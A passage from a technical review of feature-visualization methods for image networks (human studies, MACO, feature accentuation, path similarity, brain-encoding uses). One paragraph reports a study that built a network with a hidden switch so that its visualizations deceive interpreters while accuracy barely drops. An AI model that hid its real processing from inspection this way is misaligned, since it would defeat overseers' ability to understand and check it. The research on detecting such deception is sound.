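A click on a pixel of average strength scores 0.5, which represents chance. For example, if a unit responds to a small area, so that 80% of the pixels are at or below the average, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75 and one at the 40th percentile scores 0.25. Median scores for the six networks ranged from 71 to 86 on a scale of 0 to 100.

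These scores show that people can learn a good deal from the whole display, but not what the synthetic image contributes, because every participant saw all three panels and the study reports no condition without that image. This design suits the study's purpose of comparing networks rather than types of explanation. However, part of the difference between networks could come from the synthetic images, since MACO may produce clearer pictures for some networks than for others.

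The synthetic image may have contributed little to the clicking task. The heatmaps already show which parts of the photographs matter, which is what synthetic images were meant to add. They also come from the same technique that the researchers used to score the clicks. Participants see the intact photographs next to the heatmaps, so they keep the context that the blurred photographs of 2021 removed. A person who sees nine heatmaps that highlight a bird's beak can probably find the beak in a tenth photograph without other help.

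The synthetic image might be more useful for the written descriptions, where people have to decide whether a bright area stands for a shape, a colour or a texture. But the scores barely reflect this. To measure how plausible a description is, Colin and colleagues used a model that can compare text with images, and compared each description with small crops from the nine photographs. A description that names something visible in the crops can score well even if the unit responds to another property of the same area. They also measured how much different people agreed on a description, but people can agree on a wrong one.

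Confidence ratings also would not show whether a synthetic image improved people's understanding of a unit, because the image may only make them feel that they understand it. Participants were most confident about the units of DINOv2, one of the foundation models, but had the lowest median score for locating them.

This display would make it easy to test what synthetic images add. Researchers could remove the left panel for a random half of the participants and leave the photographs, heatmaps and tasks unchanged. No synthetic image would replace a photograph, which avoids the main weakness of the mixed set from 2021. Also removing the heatmaps for some participants would show whether synthetic images help only when nothing else shows people the important part of a photograph.

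Smaller recent studies had other aims. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared sparse-autoencoder units with neurons by asking 16 students whether units were interpretable, with yes, maybe or no as the possible answers. Such ratings show whether people believe they see a common theme, not whether they could predict the unit's response.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), 16 participants described two sparse-autoencoder units and then predicted how strongly each would respond to new images. The average correlation between their predictions and the true responses was 0.51 for a unit that detects branches and 0.63 for one that detects water. A language model that worked from written captions of the images reached 0.66 and 0.88. The survey checked whether such a model could stand in for human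 judges. It did not compare different kinds of reference images.

None of these studies compares a full set of photographs with the same set plus synthetic images. The evidence on mixed displays still comes from the 2021 tests with 50 crowdworkers and two researchers, who saw fewer photographs when they also saw synthetic images.

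## MACO: fixing the frequency content of the image

MACO (magnitude-constrained optimization) generated the synthetic image in the three-panel display that Colin and colleagues used in 2026. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) presented the method at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They wanted to produce legible visualizations for networks on which the 2017 recipe fails, without using a learned model of what photographs look like.

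### High frequencies in newer networks

To see what goes wrong, Fel and colleagues made ten Fourier visualizations for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 ImageNet categories. They compared the average strength of each frequency in these images with its average strength in ImageNet's training photographs. The visualizations had much more of their energy in the high frequencies than the photographs did. The team did not see this with older networks such as VGG.

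Their tentative explanation is that the scaling factors w in the Fourier parameterization favour low frequencies but don't limit high ones. If a network's gradients keep strengthening the high frequencies, fine grain eventually fills the image. MACO prevents this by keeping the strength of each frequency fixed during optimization.

### Magnitude and phase

Every wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. The Fourier transform stores both in one complex number per wave:

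z = r · e^{iφ}

where r is the magnitude and φ the phase. The 2017 recipe lets the optimizer change both.

A made-up image with one row of four pixels shows what each part does. Zero is mid-grey, and positive numbers are brighter. Any such row is the sum of a constant level, a wave that completes one cycle across the row, and a wave that completes two. All the rows in the table have the same magnitudes and differ only in the phase of the one-cycle wave.

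| Phase of the one-cycle wave | Pixels |
|---|---|
| 0° | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 4, 0 |
| 90° | 2, −2, 2, 2 |

At 0° and 180° the crests line up on one pixel and produce a bright spot, in a different place each time. At 90° they don't line up, so there is no bright spot. Edges and outlines in a photograph also come from many waves whose phases fit together.

The usual demonstration with full-size photographs combines the magnitudes from a photograph of a street with the phases from a photograph of a face, then turns the result back into pixels. The image has odd contrast and a grainy background, but most people will see a face. The opposite combination looks like the street. Alan Oppenheim and Jae Lim described combinations of this kind in 1981.

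Fel and colleagues are too sweeping when they claim that phase, not magnitude, drives human recognition of objects. One of the five papers they cite for this, by Nathalie Guyader and colleagues (2004), has a title that ends "Rapid scene categorization is an amplitude-based process", and amplitude is another word for magnitude. A street has many vertical and horizontal edges, which show up in the image's magnitudes and could help a person tell it from a beach at a glance. Phase probably matters most for recognizing a particular object, which is closer to what a visualization has to convey.

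### How MACO makes an image

MACO first computes the average magnitude of every wave over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet:

r = average over photographs x of |F(x)|

This has to happen only once. The optimizer then keeps r fixed and searches for the phases that make the unit respond most strongly:

φ* = arg max over φ of [average over τ of f(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})))]

At each step, the computer turns the fixed magnitudes and current phases into an image and applies two random changes τ. It adds weak noise, between −0.1 and 0.1 per pixel, and enlarges a random crop, covering about a quarter of the image on average, to the size the network expects. It then computes how each phase should change to raise the activation. Fel and colleagues ran 256 such steps, a tenth of the number in the 2017 recipe. The search adjusts half as many numbers and requires no choice of scaling factors or penalty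 weight.

The crops probably lead the optimizer to repeat the same feature across the image, because a random quarter of it should activate the unit. Görgün and colleagues later found that repetition was one of the faults in MACO's images.

The fixed magnitudes may add to the clutter. They determine the sum of the squared pixel values, which is 16 for every row in the table above, so the optimizer can move structure around but can't remove it. Some of that structure may end up in parts of the image where it doesn't help activate the unit.

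MACO's transparency map is meant to hide such areas. To find out how to change the phases, the computer already has to work out how the activation depends on each pixel:

∂f/∂φ = ∂f/∂x · ∂x/∂φ

MACO averages the pixel gradients ∂f/∂x from every optimization step and makes the areas with low averages transparent in the finished picture. This takes almost no extra computation. It resembles SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages gradients over noisy copies of a photograph to show which areas matter to a network. But MACO's average gives early steps as much weight as late ones, so an area that mattered only at the beginning can stay visible.

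### Why a natural spectrum is not enough

The constraint doesn't ensure that the images "lie in the space of natural images", although the paper's abstract claims it does. Keeping a photograph's magnitudes but replacing its phases with random numbers produces cloudy, formless noise, and a search that begins with random phases starts from such an image. Anything recognizable that appears later comes from the phases, which the optimizer adjusts by following the network's gradients, as in the older method. The constraint limits how much fine grain an image can contain, but not how the optimizer arranges it.

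The constraint also rules out nearly all real photographs, because hardly any has exactly the average magnitudes. A photograph of a clear sky has almost no high frequencies, and one of a picket fence has much of its energy at a few frequencies. For a unit that detects fine mesh, MACO can't use more of the relevant frequencies than the average photograph contains, though it can concentrate them in one part of the image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, saying that a visualization may have to depart from the natural spectrum to show some of what a network has learned, including spurious features.

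MACO's images can still contain things a photograph would not. Those for one vision transformer show phantom objects, which the team takes as a sign that the network largely ignores hue. They attribute this to the common practice of randomly altering training photographs.

### The benchmark scores

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier parameterization and with optimization of raw pixels. Both alternatives used ten random transformations from a standard software library. The team tested the methods on two vision transformers, ViT and FlexiViT, and on ResNetV2, a deep convolutional network. Each method produced one image per network for each of 500 ImageNet categories. The team excluded methods with learned image priors because such priors push images towards natural ones, which improves the scores almost automatically.

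The plausibility score (lower is better) is the distance from a visualization to the closest photograph of the same category, measured in the network's intermediate activations.

FID, short for Fréchet inception distance, compares two whole sets of images. A separate network, Inception v3, turns each image into a list of numbers. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average lists for the two sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are matrices that record how the numbers vary together within each set, then

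FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is zero when the two sets have the same averages and the same variation. Here one set consisted of visualizations and the other of photographs from ImageNet's validation set. (The abbreviation does not always mean this. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, his doctoral thesis, also uses it for a different distance between sets of activations.)

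The transferability score in the table is the percentage of visualizations that other classifiers assign to the intended category, averaged over six classifiers.

| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | Raw pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
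| | Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| | Raw pixels | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |
| Transferability (higher is better) | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

MACO scores best on every measure. Its transferability is far higher than the Fourier method's, but its FID is only 2 to 8% lower. All the FID values are very high. Good image generators reach single digits on ImageNet, although researchers measure them on much larger image sets, and small sets inflate the score. By FID, MACO's images are slightly closer to photographs than the older methods' images, but still far from them.

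The team also used FlexiViT to test the method with parts removed one at a time. The absolute numbers differ from those in the main benchmark, so they can be compared only with one another. The last column shows how strongly the images activate their category's output.

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.1 |
| MACO without map, crops or noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
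| Fourier with its transformations | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| Fourier without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

When MACO only fixes the magnitudes, without crops or noise, it scores about the same as the Fourier method without transformations, slightly better on plausibility and slightly worse on FID. MACO's improvement therefore depends heavily on the crops and noise. These may work well only because the magnitudes are fixed, but we can't tell from this benchmark because the Fourier method used different transformations.

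Görgün and colleagues later gave both methods the same crops and noise, so that only the magnitude constraint differed. Four of the five networks classified MACO's images correctly more often than the Fourier images, while DenseNet121 did better on the Fourier images. The rates for MACO ranged from 9% to 66%, far lower than the 2023 transferability scores would suggest. The constraint seems to help, but less reliably than the original benchmark implies.

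None of these scores measures how well an image explains a unit. The plausibility score and FID both improve as images get closer to ordinary photographs of a category, so unaltered photographs would easily beat every method in the table. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realistic images are not necessarily effective explanations. They attribute the finding that people learn more from dataset examples partly to the unrealistic look of earlier visualizations. If they are right, more realistic images should narrow the gap, but only a test with people can show whether they do.

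### The human experiment of 2023

The paper's appendix describes such a test, a variant of the occlusion task. Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people in September 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance and analysed the other 174. Each participant belonged to one of four groups:

- Fourier visualizations
- MACO images with the transparency map
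- MACO images without the map
- no reference images

The experiment thus had a no-reference control, but no group saw natural exemplars.

The units were the outputs for 19 ImageNet categories, including peacock, broccoli and computer mouse, in VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. In each trial, participants saw four visualizations in a two-by-two grid, next to the two covered versions of a photograph. Each participant completed 57 trials, one for each combination of category and network, and never saw the same photograph twice. They got feedback during six practice trials but not afterwards.

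One square covered the part of the photograph that most affected the unit. In a pilot study with 42 people, the team placed the other square as in 2021, often over plain background. Participants without references were right 83% of the time. In the main experiment, the team therefore placed the second square over an object of a different category or another part of the same object.

The team analysed the answers with a logistic regression that allowed for differences between participants and between categories. It estimates differences in log-odds, where the odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer. The table also shows what each difference means for the odds.

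| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without map, against no references | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| MACO with map, against no references | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| MACO without map, against Fourier | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| MACO with map, against Fourier | 0.43 | 1.5 |

Each difference has a standard error of 0.13, and all four are significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.005 for the last, below 0.0001 for the others). For example, if people without references were right 60% of the time, the Fourier group would be right about 66% of the time, the group given MACO with the map 75%, and the group given MACO without it 79%.

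This is good evidence that MACO's images help people more than the older ones, at least for category outputs. The transparency map did not measurably help. The group that saw it scored somewhat lower than the group that didn't, though not significantly.

The evidence that the older images don't help at all is weaker. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models while the Fourier method does not, because the Fourier group did not differ significantly from the group without references. But the estimates in the table imply that the Fourier group was ahead by about 0.26, twice the usual standard error in this analysis. A small benefit is quite possible, and Zimmermann and colleagues found one in 2021 for units inside a network.

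The analysis also doesn't show that MACO has a special advantage on newer networks. The team compared a statistical model that let the effect of the images vary by network with one that didn't, and chose the simpler one because it fitted marginally better for its complexity. The reported differences are therefore averages over all three networks, including VGG16, on which the older method still works reasonably well. Participants found the vision transformer significantly harder to predict than either of the other two networks.

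Testing only category outputs made the task easier in another way. A participant who recognizes broccoli in the four pictures only has to find the broccoli in a photograph. The word "broccoli" or four photographs might have worked just as well as the pictures. The experiment did not include units inside the network, which often have no such name.

### Later tests and uses

In 2025, Görgün and colleagues published a smaller occlusion test with 42 people that included MACO. For outputs of a ResNet50, participants were right 92.9% of the time with MACO's images and 90.5% with Fourier images. For units inside the network, the figures were 88.9% and 87.3%. The percentages and the design are consistent with 42 answers per method for the outputs and 126 for the inner units, in which case MACO led by one answer for the outputs and two for the inner units. Scores this high also left little room for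 a difference, and without a group that saw no reference images, it is hard to tell how much the images helped. This test did not include natural exemplars either.

No published human test appears to compare MACO's images with natural exemplars, although researchers often show the two together. Fel and colleagues did so on Lens, a website that covers all 1,000 ImageNet categories of a ResNet50. For each category, it shows the main directions in the network's activations, each with a MACO image and the best-matching photograph crops. They hoped that showing each direction in two ways would make people less likely to see only what they expect. Fel adds in his thesis that crops alone may be too restrictive a way to explain a direction.

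*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO as one step in a method for explaining a classifier's decisions in words. This step makes a single image for all the neurons behind a prediction by maximizing the sum of their activations. The paper justifies using MACO by stating that it keeps images within the distribution of natural ones, but random phases disprove that claim.

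The older method is also still in use. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) describes visualizations made with a Fourier parameterization, random shifts, rotations of up to 15 degrees, small changes of scale and 2,048 steps. ImageNet's average magnitudes would poorly reflect what is natural for images this specialized, so anyone using MACO would first have to compute new averages from images of the same kind.

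## Feature accentuation: exaggerating what a unit detects in a real photograph

Feature accentuation starts from a real photograph, whereas MACO starts from noise. The method edits the photograph so that a chosen unit responds more strongly, with a penalty that keeps the result close to the original. Chris Hamblin, Thomas Fel (who also led the work on MACO) and colleagues presented it in *Feature Accentuation* in February 2024.

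Feature accentuation aims to explain why a unit responded to a particular photograph. The main example is a picture of an iguana that raises several of InceptionV1's category outputs at once. A heatmap can show which area matters for each output, but not what about that area matters. An ordinary visualization of each output shows what excites it in general, which is hard to relate to the iguana. Accentuation makes the iguana look more like each category in turn, such as a terrapin, so a viewer can see which parts of the animal the optimizer built on.

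Others had started from seed images before, including Nguyen and colleagues, who used cluster averages. According to Hamblin and colleagues, starting from a photograph had given useful results only with networks trained to resist adversarial examples or with help from a separate generative model. With ordinary networks, an unconstrained search spread hallucinated details over the whole picture, as in the DeepDream images of 2015, while a search kept close to the photograph changed the activations greatly but left the image looking the same, as in an adversarial example. The team wanted visible, local edits from an ordinary network, without a second model that could add content of its own.

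### The objective

The computer searches for

z* = arg max over z of { f_v(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − λ · ‖f_ℓ(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − f_ℓ(τ(x₀))‖ }

averaged over random transformations τ. The symbols mean the following:

- x₀ is the seed image, here the photograph to be explained.
- z holds the strengths and phases of the image's waves. The search starts from the values for x₀, and F⁻¹ turns z back into pixels.
- τ is a random crop, enlarged to the size the network expects, sometimes with added noise.
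- f_v is the response of the unit, where v is its list of weights.
- f_ℓ is the full list of activations in an earlier layer ℓ.
- ‖ ‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers.
- λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The first term is the usual activation maximization. The second grows with the distance between the edited image and the photograph in layer ℓ. An edit therefore improves the objective only if it raises the unit's response by more than λ times the distance it adds.

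As an invented example, suppose that sharpening the scales on the iguana's neck raises the response by 6 and moves the early activations by 2, while adding a faint pattern to the background raises the response by 2 and moves a different set of early activations by 4. With λ = 0.1, the best result contains both edits. With λ = 1, sharpening the scales adds 6 − 2 = 4 to the total, but the pattern would lower it by 2, so only the scales change. With λ = 4, either edit would lower the total, so the photograph stays as it is.

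For category outputs, Hamblin and colleagues ran 100 steps, fewer than half as many as MACO uses, and averaged 16 random crops at each step. They kept the learning rate, which sets the step size, at 0.05. Rates that work when starting from noise can move the image far from the photograph in the first few steps, and later steps may never bring it back.

### Crops and the layer for the penalty

The photograph and the edited image always get the same crop, because activations in an early layer form a grid that follows the layout of the picture. If one crop showed the iguana's head and the other its tail, the distance would be large even if the optimizer had changed nothing. With matching crops, the distance is zero until the optimizer changes the image.

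The crops range from 5% to 99% of the image's size and are positioned uniformly at random, whereas MACO's are concentrated near the centre. Enlarging a small crop lets the optimizer work on fine details, which makes the result crisper, but using only small crops fills the picture with tiny hallucinated objects. The full range of sizes gave the best balance. For single neurons inside the network, the crops had to be at least 60% of the image's size.

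Earlier methods often measured the distance from the photograph in pixels, which works badly for a reason that a simple case makes clear. Take three plain pictures of 100 pixels each: one with every pixel at a brightness of 0.50, one with every pixel at 0.52, and one with stripes that alternate between the two. The pixel distances are:

| Pictures compared | Pixel distance |
|---|---|
| Dark and light | √(100 × 0.02²) = 0.20 |
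| Stripes and dark | √(50 × 0.02²) = 0.14 |
| Stripes and light | √(50 × 0.02²) = 0.14 |

By this measure, the striped picture is closer to each plain one than they are to each other. A person would say the opposite, since faint stripes can be visible when two plain greys look identical. The early layers of an image network contain edge detectors, so the striped picture is also far from the other two when distance is measured there. Faint patterns add little to a pixel penalty, so the optimizer spreads them over the background. In Hamblin and colleagues' maps of the changes made to a photograph, the background had a visible pattern with a pixel penalty but smooth changes with a penalty in an early layer.

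Very deep layers cause a different problem because they discard much of the detail in a picture. Very different pictures can have almost the same activations there, so the penalty no longer prevents distortions. The team used a fairly early layer, mixed3a, for InceptionV1, though other early layers gave similar results. For four other convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18), they chose the layer closest to a quarter of the way through. All of these are older networks, and the paper shows no accentuations for vision transformers, where the 2017 recipe had failed and MACO was supposed to help.

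### Too little and too much regularization

With λ at zero, the iguana picture changes everywhere, and much of the original photograph disappears. With a very large λ, the picture doesn't visibly change. Raising λ through the range in between, which the paper calls the sensitive region, gradually brings the picture back to the photograph.

Researchers can find this range without looking at pictures. The distance between the edited image and the photograph in layer ℓ levels off when λ is very small or very large, and λ is useful where the distance lies between those two levels. The team measured this distance for 50 random photographs in InceptionV1 and VGG11, editing each one towards its second-highest category, with λ from a millionth to a million. The useful values differed a lot between the two networks but much less between photographs in the same network. Researchers can therefore tune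 λ once for each network and layer and reuse it for many images.

There is no rule for choosing λ within the sensitive region. A low value makes the edit easier to notice but lets the optimizer add things that have little to do with the photograph.

### Fourier, pixels or MACO

Hamblin and colleagues compared three ways to represent the image during the search. Adjusting pixels directly produced adversarial noise, even when the search started from the photograph. The Fourier parameterization and MACO produced changes that a person could recognize.

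The team altered MACO because magnitudes averaged over many photographs would not match those of the seed. They instead fixed the magnitudes to those of each seed photograph and let the optimizer change only the phases, so the edited image kept the photograph's exact frequency content. The result looked slightly noisier and had less contrast than the Fourier version. The team attributes this to MACO being too constrained for the task, which makes sense because the optimizer cannot change the magnitudes.

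They recommend the Fourier parameterization for most purposes, although they suggest that MACO may suit deeper networks. They compared the methods by appearance, making images with each at six values of λ between 0.05 and 10 and picking the most natural-looking one. Their preference for the older technique still deserves some weight because the team included MACO's lead author.

### The school bus in the iguana

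Accentuation can also produce an object that the photograph doesn't contain. When the team edited the iguana photograph towards the categories it inhibited most, one result had clear features of a school bus. Nothing in the original photograph had excited the "school bus" output, but someone who saw only the edited picture might think the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana.

The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether the feature was there. *Feature Accentuation* points out that the opposite error is also possible, because a photograph that already shows the feature perfectly would be at a local peak of the unit's activation and would not change at all. This is probably rare for ordinary photographs, since optimized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. But a strong penalty could stop such a photograph from changing.

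The remedy is a mask that hides the edited picture wherever the original photograph did not activate the unit. The mask can come from any attribution method, which scores each area of a photograph by how much it contributed to the unit's response. Researchers usually turn these scores into a heatmap by stretching them to fill the range from 0 to 1 within each picture. This makes the highest-scoring area bright even if its score is tiny, so a heatmap for "bus" would always highlight some part of an iguana. In a photograph full of bananas, stretching can make some bananas look unimportant only because others scored slightly higher.

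Hamblin and colleagues instead compare each score with the scores from a large set of photographs. They pool all these scores and choose two percentiles, p₁ and p₂. If P₁ and P₂ are the scores at those percentiles, an area with score u gets the opacity

N(u) = 0  if u ≤ P₁
N(u) = (u − P₁)/(P₂ − P₁)  if P₁ < u < P₂
N(u) = 1  if u ≥ P₂

For example, if P₁ is 2 and P₂ is 10, an iguana photograph whose highest score for "school bus" is 1 has an empty mask, and the painted-in bus disappears. A photograph with scores above 10 everywhere stays fully visible. For channels inside a convolutional network, the scores can come from the channel's own activation map.

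The mask solves the school bus problem as long as the attribution is right. The optimization shows what to look for, but a separate technique is used to determine whether it was in the photograph. Heatmap methods have well-known faults, which the paper lists as a reason to want something better. The mask also does nothing about misleading edits in areas that did matter.

The team used masked accentuations to examine misclassified photographs. InceptionV1 labelled one picture of a barber shop as a truck, and the accentuated version suggests that the wrinkled curtain resembled a truck's side. In a picture of archery labelled as a chainsaw, accentuation turned the arrows' orange tips into the handle and their grey shafts into the blade. These explanations are plausible. Researchers could test them by covering the curtain or the arrows and measuring whether the wrong output falls, but the paper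 doesn't report such a test.

### Do ordinary visualizations follow natural paths?

An image can excite a unit through activations in earlier layers that no photograph would produce. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) gave an extreme example in *Don't trust your eyes*, where they built a network to deceive its users. One output responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut. A small added classifier detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image and switches between two signals. It is right 99.5% of the time, because synthetic images differ from photographs at every stage of the optimization. Manipulating every output of InceptionV1 this way lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

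Ordinary networks don't contain such a switch, but they might still process the two kinds of image differently. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues measured path similarity in an unaltered InceptionV1. They chose ten random ImageNet categories and made ten visualizations for each category's output with the 2017 recipe. In each layer, they then calculated rank correlations between the activations of pairs of images and put them on a common scale:

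s = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between a category's photographs and its visualizations, r_same is the average between photographs of the same category, and r_diff between photographs of different categories. A score of 1 means a visualization of a cat resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

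The scores were close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images, and they recommend running this check on every new method.

A low score does not prove that a visualization misrepresents what a unit detects. Photographs of cats share other features besides the cats, such as fur-coloured backgrounds, sofas and out-of-focus blur. An optimized image is supposed to leave out whatever doesn't raise the unit's response, which makes it less similar to the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues say that a high score on this check is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and that strongly activating photographs would pass it but could still mislead people.

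They also proved a more general limit. For neural networks in general, knowing which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly it responds to each, can't guarantee better predictions of its response to other images than always guessing the middle of the range. Accentuation instead shows how the response can rise near one photograph, but it comes with no guarantee for other photographs. The theorem also doesn't rule out that people do well on typical units of trained networks.

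### The test on 1,751 photographs

Hamblin and colleagues applied the path-similarity check to accentuation, using ordinary (Pearson) correlations instead of rank correlations. They took all 1,751 validation photographs that InceptionV1 classified correctly from 50 random ImageNet categories, and edited each one towards its own category at λ values of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. At each layer, they calculated each photograph's average correlation with the other photographs in its category. They did the same for each accentuated image, excluding its seed photograph, which would have inflated the average.

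Ordinary visualizations again did badly in most layers. Accentuated images did about as well as photographs, and better on average, which is why the paper calls them "super-natural".

Most of this similarity comes from the seed photograph. Without any editing, the accentuated images would score exactly as high as photographs, because they would be photographs. A strong penalty keeps them close to that level, especially in the early layers. The comparison with visualizations made from noise therefore confirms, unsurprisingly, that starting from a photograph and staying near it preserves natural activations. The result at λ = 0 is more informative because it shows that the seed alone is not enough to keep activations natural. Without the penalty, even images that started from photographs drifted towards the activations of ordinary visualizations.

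The test also used the easiest cases, in which the network had classified the photograph correctly and the optimizer strengthened that same category. The paper's examples that most need explaining, such as an iguana edited towards "terrapin" or a barber shop that the network misclassified as a truck, require the optimizer to strengthen something other than the photograph's main content. The test did not cover units inside the network either.

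### Why a "super-natural" score does not mean a typical image

Surprisingly, accentuated images correlate more strongly with photographs than photographs do with each other. An image can correlate this strongly without being typical, because being close to the average raises its correlations.

Suppose the activations of each photograph in a category are the sum of a shared part, the same for all of them, and an individual part. Each part has a variance of 1 across the layer, and the individual parts are unrelated to the shared part and to one another. Two photographs then have only the shared part in common, and their correlation is

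1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.50

Averaging many photographs cancels out the individual parts and leaves the shared one, with a variance of 1. The correlation between this average and any photograph is

1 / √(1 × 2) = 0.71

The average scores higher than any member of the category but resembles none of them, because it lacks the large individual part that each member has.

Accentuation probably works in a similar way. If the optimizer doubles the shared part and leaves the individual part alone, the variance becomes 4 + 1 = 5, and the correlation with other photographs rises to

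2 / √(5 × 2) = 0.63

This image is not closer to ordinary photographs in any everyday sense. Its activations vary about 1.6 times (√5/√2) as much as theirs, but correlation ignores overall strength. An exaggerated picture of a cat can score higher than a photograph of a real one for the same reason that a caricature can be easier to recognize than a snapshot.

The result is better described as "prototypical", a word the paper also uses. It is good evidence that the edits strengthen features that photographs of the category share, rather than random noise. To show that the images are also natural, researchers would have to test whether the activations they produce fall within the normal range for photographs, or train a classifier to tell the two apart. A classifier of that kind distinguished ordinary visualizations from photographs almost perfectly.

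Accentuated images become less similar to their seeds as λ falls, and the λ that makes them most similar to their category is not the one that makes them most similar to their seed. Hamblin and colleagues note that the images reach their high scores partly through activations found in other photographs. An explanation of why a unit responded to a particular photograph of an iguana can therefore be clearer but less accurate if it draws on other iguana photographs.

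### Randomizing the network's weights

Some heatmap methods produce nearly the same picture for a trained network and one with random weights, so they reveal little about what the network learned. Hamblin and colleagues tested accentuation for this fault with a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. They edited the photograph towards the four categories with the highest outputs and replaced the weights of more and more layers with random numbers.

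With the trained weights, the bird changed towards each target species. After the team randomized some layers, it changed towards seemingly arbitrary things, and after they randomized more, it stopped changing. Accentuation thus depends on what the network has learned, which is a minimum requirement for the method. The point at which the changes stopped is harder to interpret, because the team kept λ at 0.1 throughout, although their own results show that the right λ depends on the network. A randomized network may need a much smaller λ to produce visible changes.

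### Accentuating for brain cells

Later uses of accentuation have mostly been in neuroscience. Researchers often predict a small brain region's response to a picture with an encoding model, which is a weighted sum of a network's activations. They fit the weights by regression on recorded responses. The sum has the same form as f_v, so the same software can edit a photograph to raise the region's predicted response.

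Prince, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting distributed population codes with feature-accentuated visual encoding models*, applied feature accentuation to brain scans of people looking at everyday scenes. When a scene included people, the researchers could attribute the response of face-selective regions to the people and that of scene-selective regions to the surroundings. In *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, by Prince, Park and colleagues (2024), editing an indoor scene for a face-selective region exaggerated the faces and left the background almost untouched, while editing it for a scene-selective region removed the people and emphasized the walls.

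They also edited 50 pictures using one person's encoding model and found that a second person's model predicted the intended rise or fall in response. All of these responses were model predictions, and the team said the critical next step was to show the pictures to people in a scanner.

In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist adversarial examples. Both predicted the neurons' responses to natural photographs about equally well. For each recording site, they made a series of accentuated images meant to produce specific levels of activity and showed them to the same monkey the next day.

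Images from the resistant network controlled the neurons precisely, but images from the ordinary network were far less effective. The resistant network's images had stronger outlines, such as face-like curves, while the ordinary network had mainly changed textures, such as fur. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a theory of why a network that predicts neurons well can still fail to control them, in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*.

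The researchers interpreted the monkey result as a difference between the networks, in which adversarial training produces features closer to those the brain uses. The result may also reflect a weakness in accentuation itself. Hamblin and colleagues presented the method as working without adversarial training, and its images from ordinary networks do look meaningful. But if some of the added texture acts like an adversarial pattern, it would raise the network's prediction much more than the neuron's response. Someone studying such an image to understand a unit would then focus on details that rarely matter in ordinary photographs.

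## Whether accentuated images help people more than dataset examples

*Feature Accentuation* also reports an experiment with people, which appears to be the only public test that compares one of the newer kinds of synthetic image directly with dataset examples. The tests of MACO had no such condition. Hamblin and colleagues accepted the earlier finding that dataset examples explain units better than ordinary visualizations do, so they looked at a case where dataset examples might fail, when a photograph excites a unit for a reason that the unit's strongest dataset example doesn't show. For example, if the strongest example shows a knotted rope, it may do little to explain why the unit also responded to a pretzel. An exaggerated version of the pretzel might show that the crossing strands matter.

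### How the team built the questions

The experiment used 50 randomly chosen units from mixed4e, a layer about two thirds of the way through InceptionV1. For each unit, the team recorded its activations at 49 positions in each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which gives 2.45 million activations. Each activation belongs to a crop, the area of the photograph that mainly influences it. From these crops, the team prepared five images per unit:

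1. The dataset example is the crop that activates the unit most.
2. The target is the picture to be explained. Among the 1,000 strongest activations, the team took the crop least similar to the dataset example.
3. The accentuated image starts from the target. The optimizer ran for 100 steps to raise the unit's response at that position, with the usual penalty for moving away from the photograph in an early layer (λ = 0.1).
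4. The incorrect choice is the crop most similar to the target among those that don't activate the unit at all.
5. The correct choice is the crop that activates the unit most among those about as similar to the target as the incorrect choice is.

Similarity here means the cosine similarity between two crops' activations across all channels of mixed4e, and "about as similar" means within 0.05. Each crop in a trial came from a different photograph.

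The targets had unusual content but still activated the unit strongly, since they came from its 1,000 strongest activations, the top 0.04%. Participants saw two choices and had to pick the one that activates the unit more. Both choices resemble the target about equally, so picking the closer match should not work, and participants have to know which aspect of the target excites the unit.

The matching even puts the correct choice at a slight disadvantage. The similarity measure includes the unit's own channel, where only the correct choice shares the target's high activation. To reach the same overall similarity, the correct choice must resemble the target a little less in the other channels. All this makes the task much harder than the 2020 task, so its scores can't be compared with the 82% and 92% from that study.

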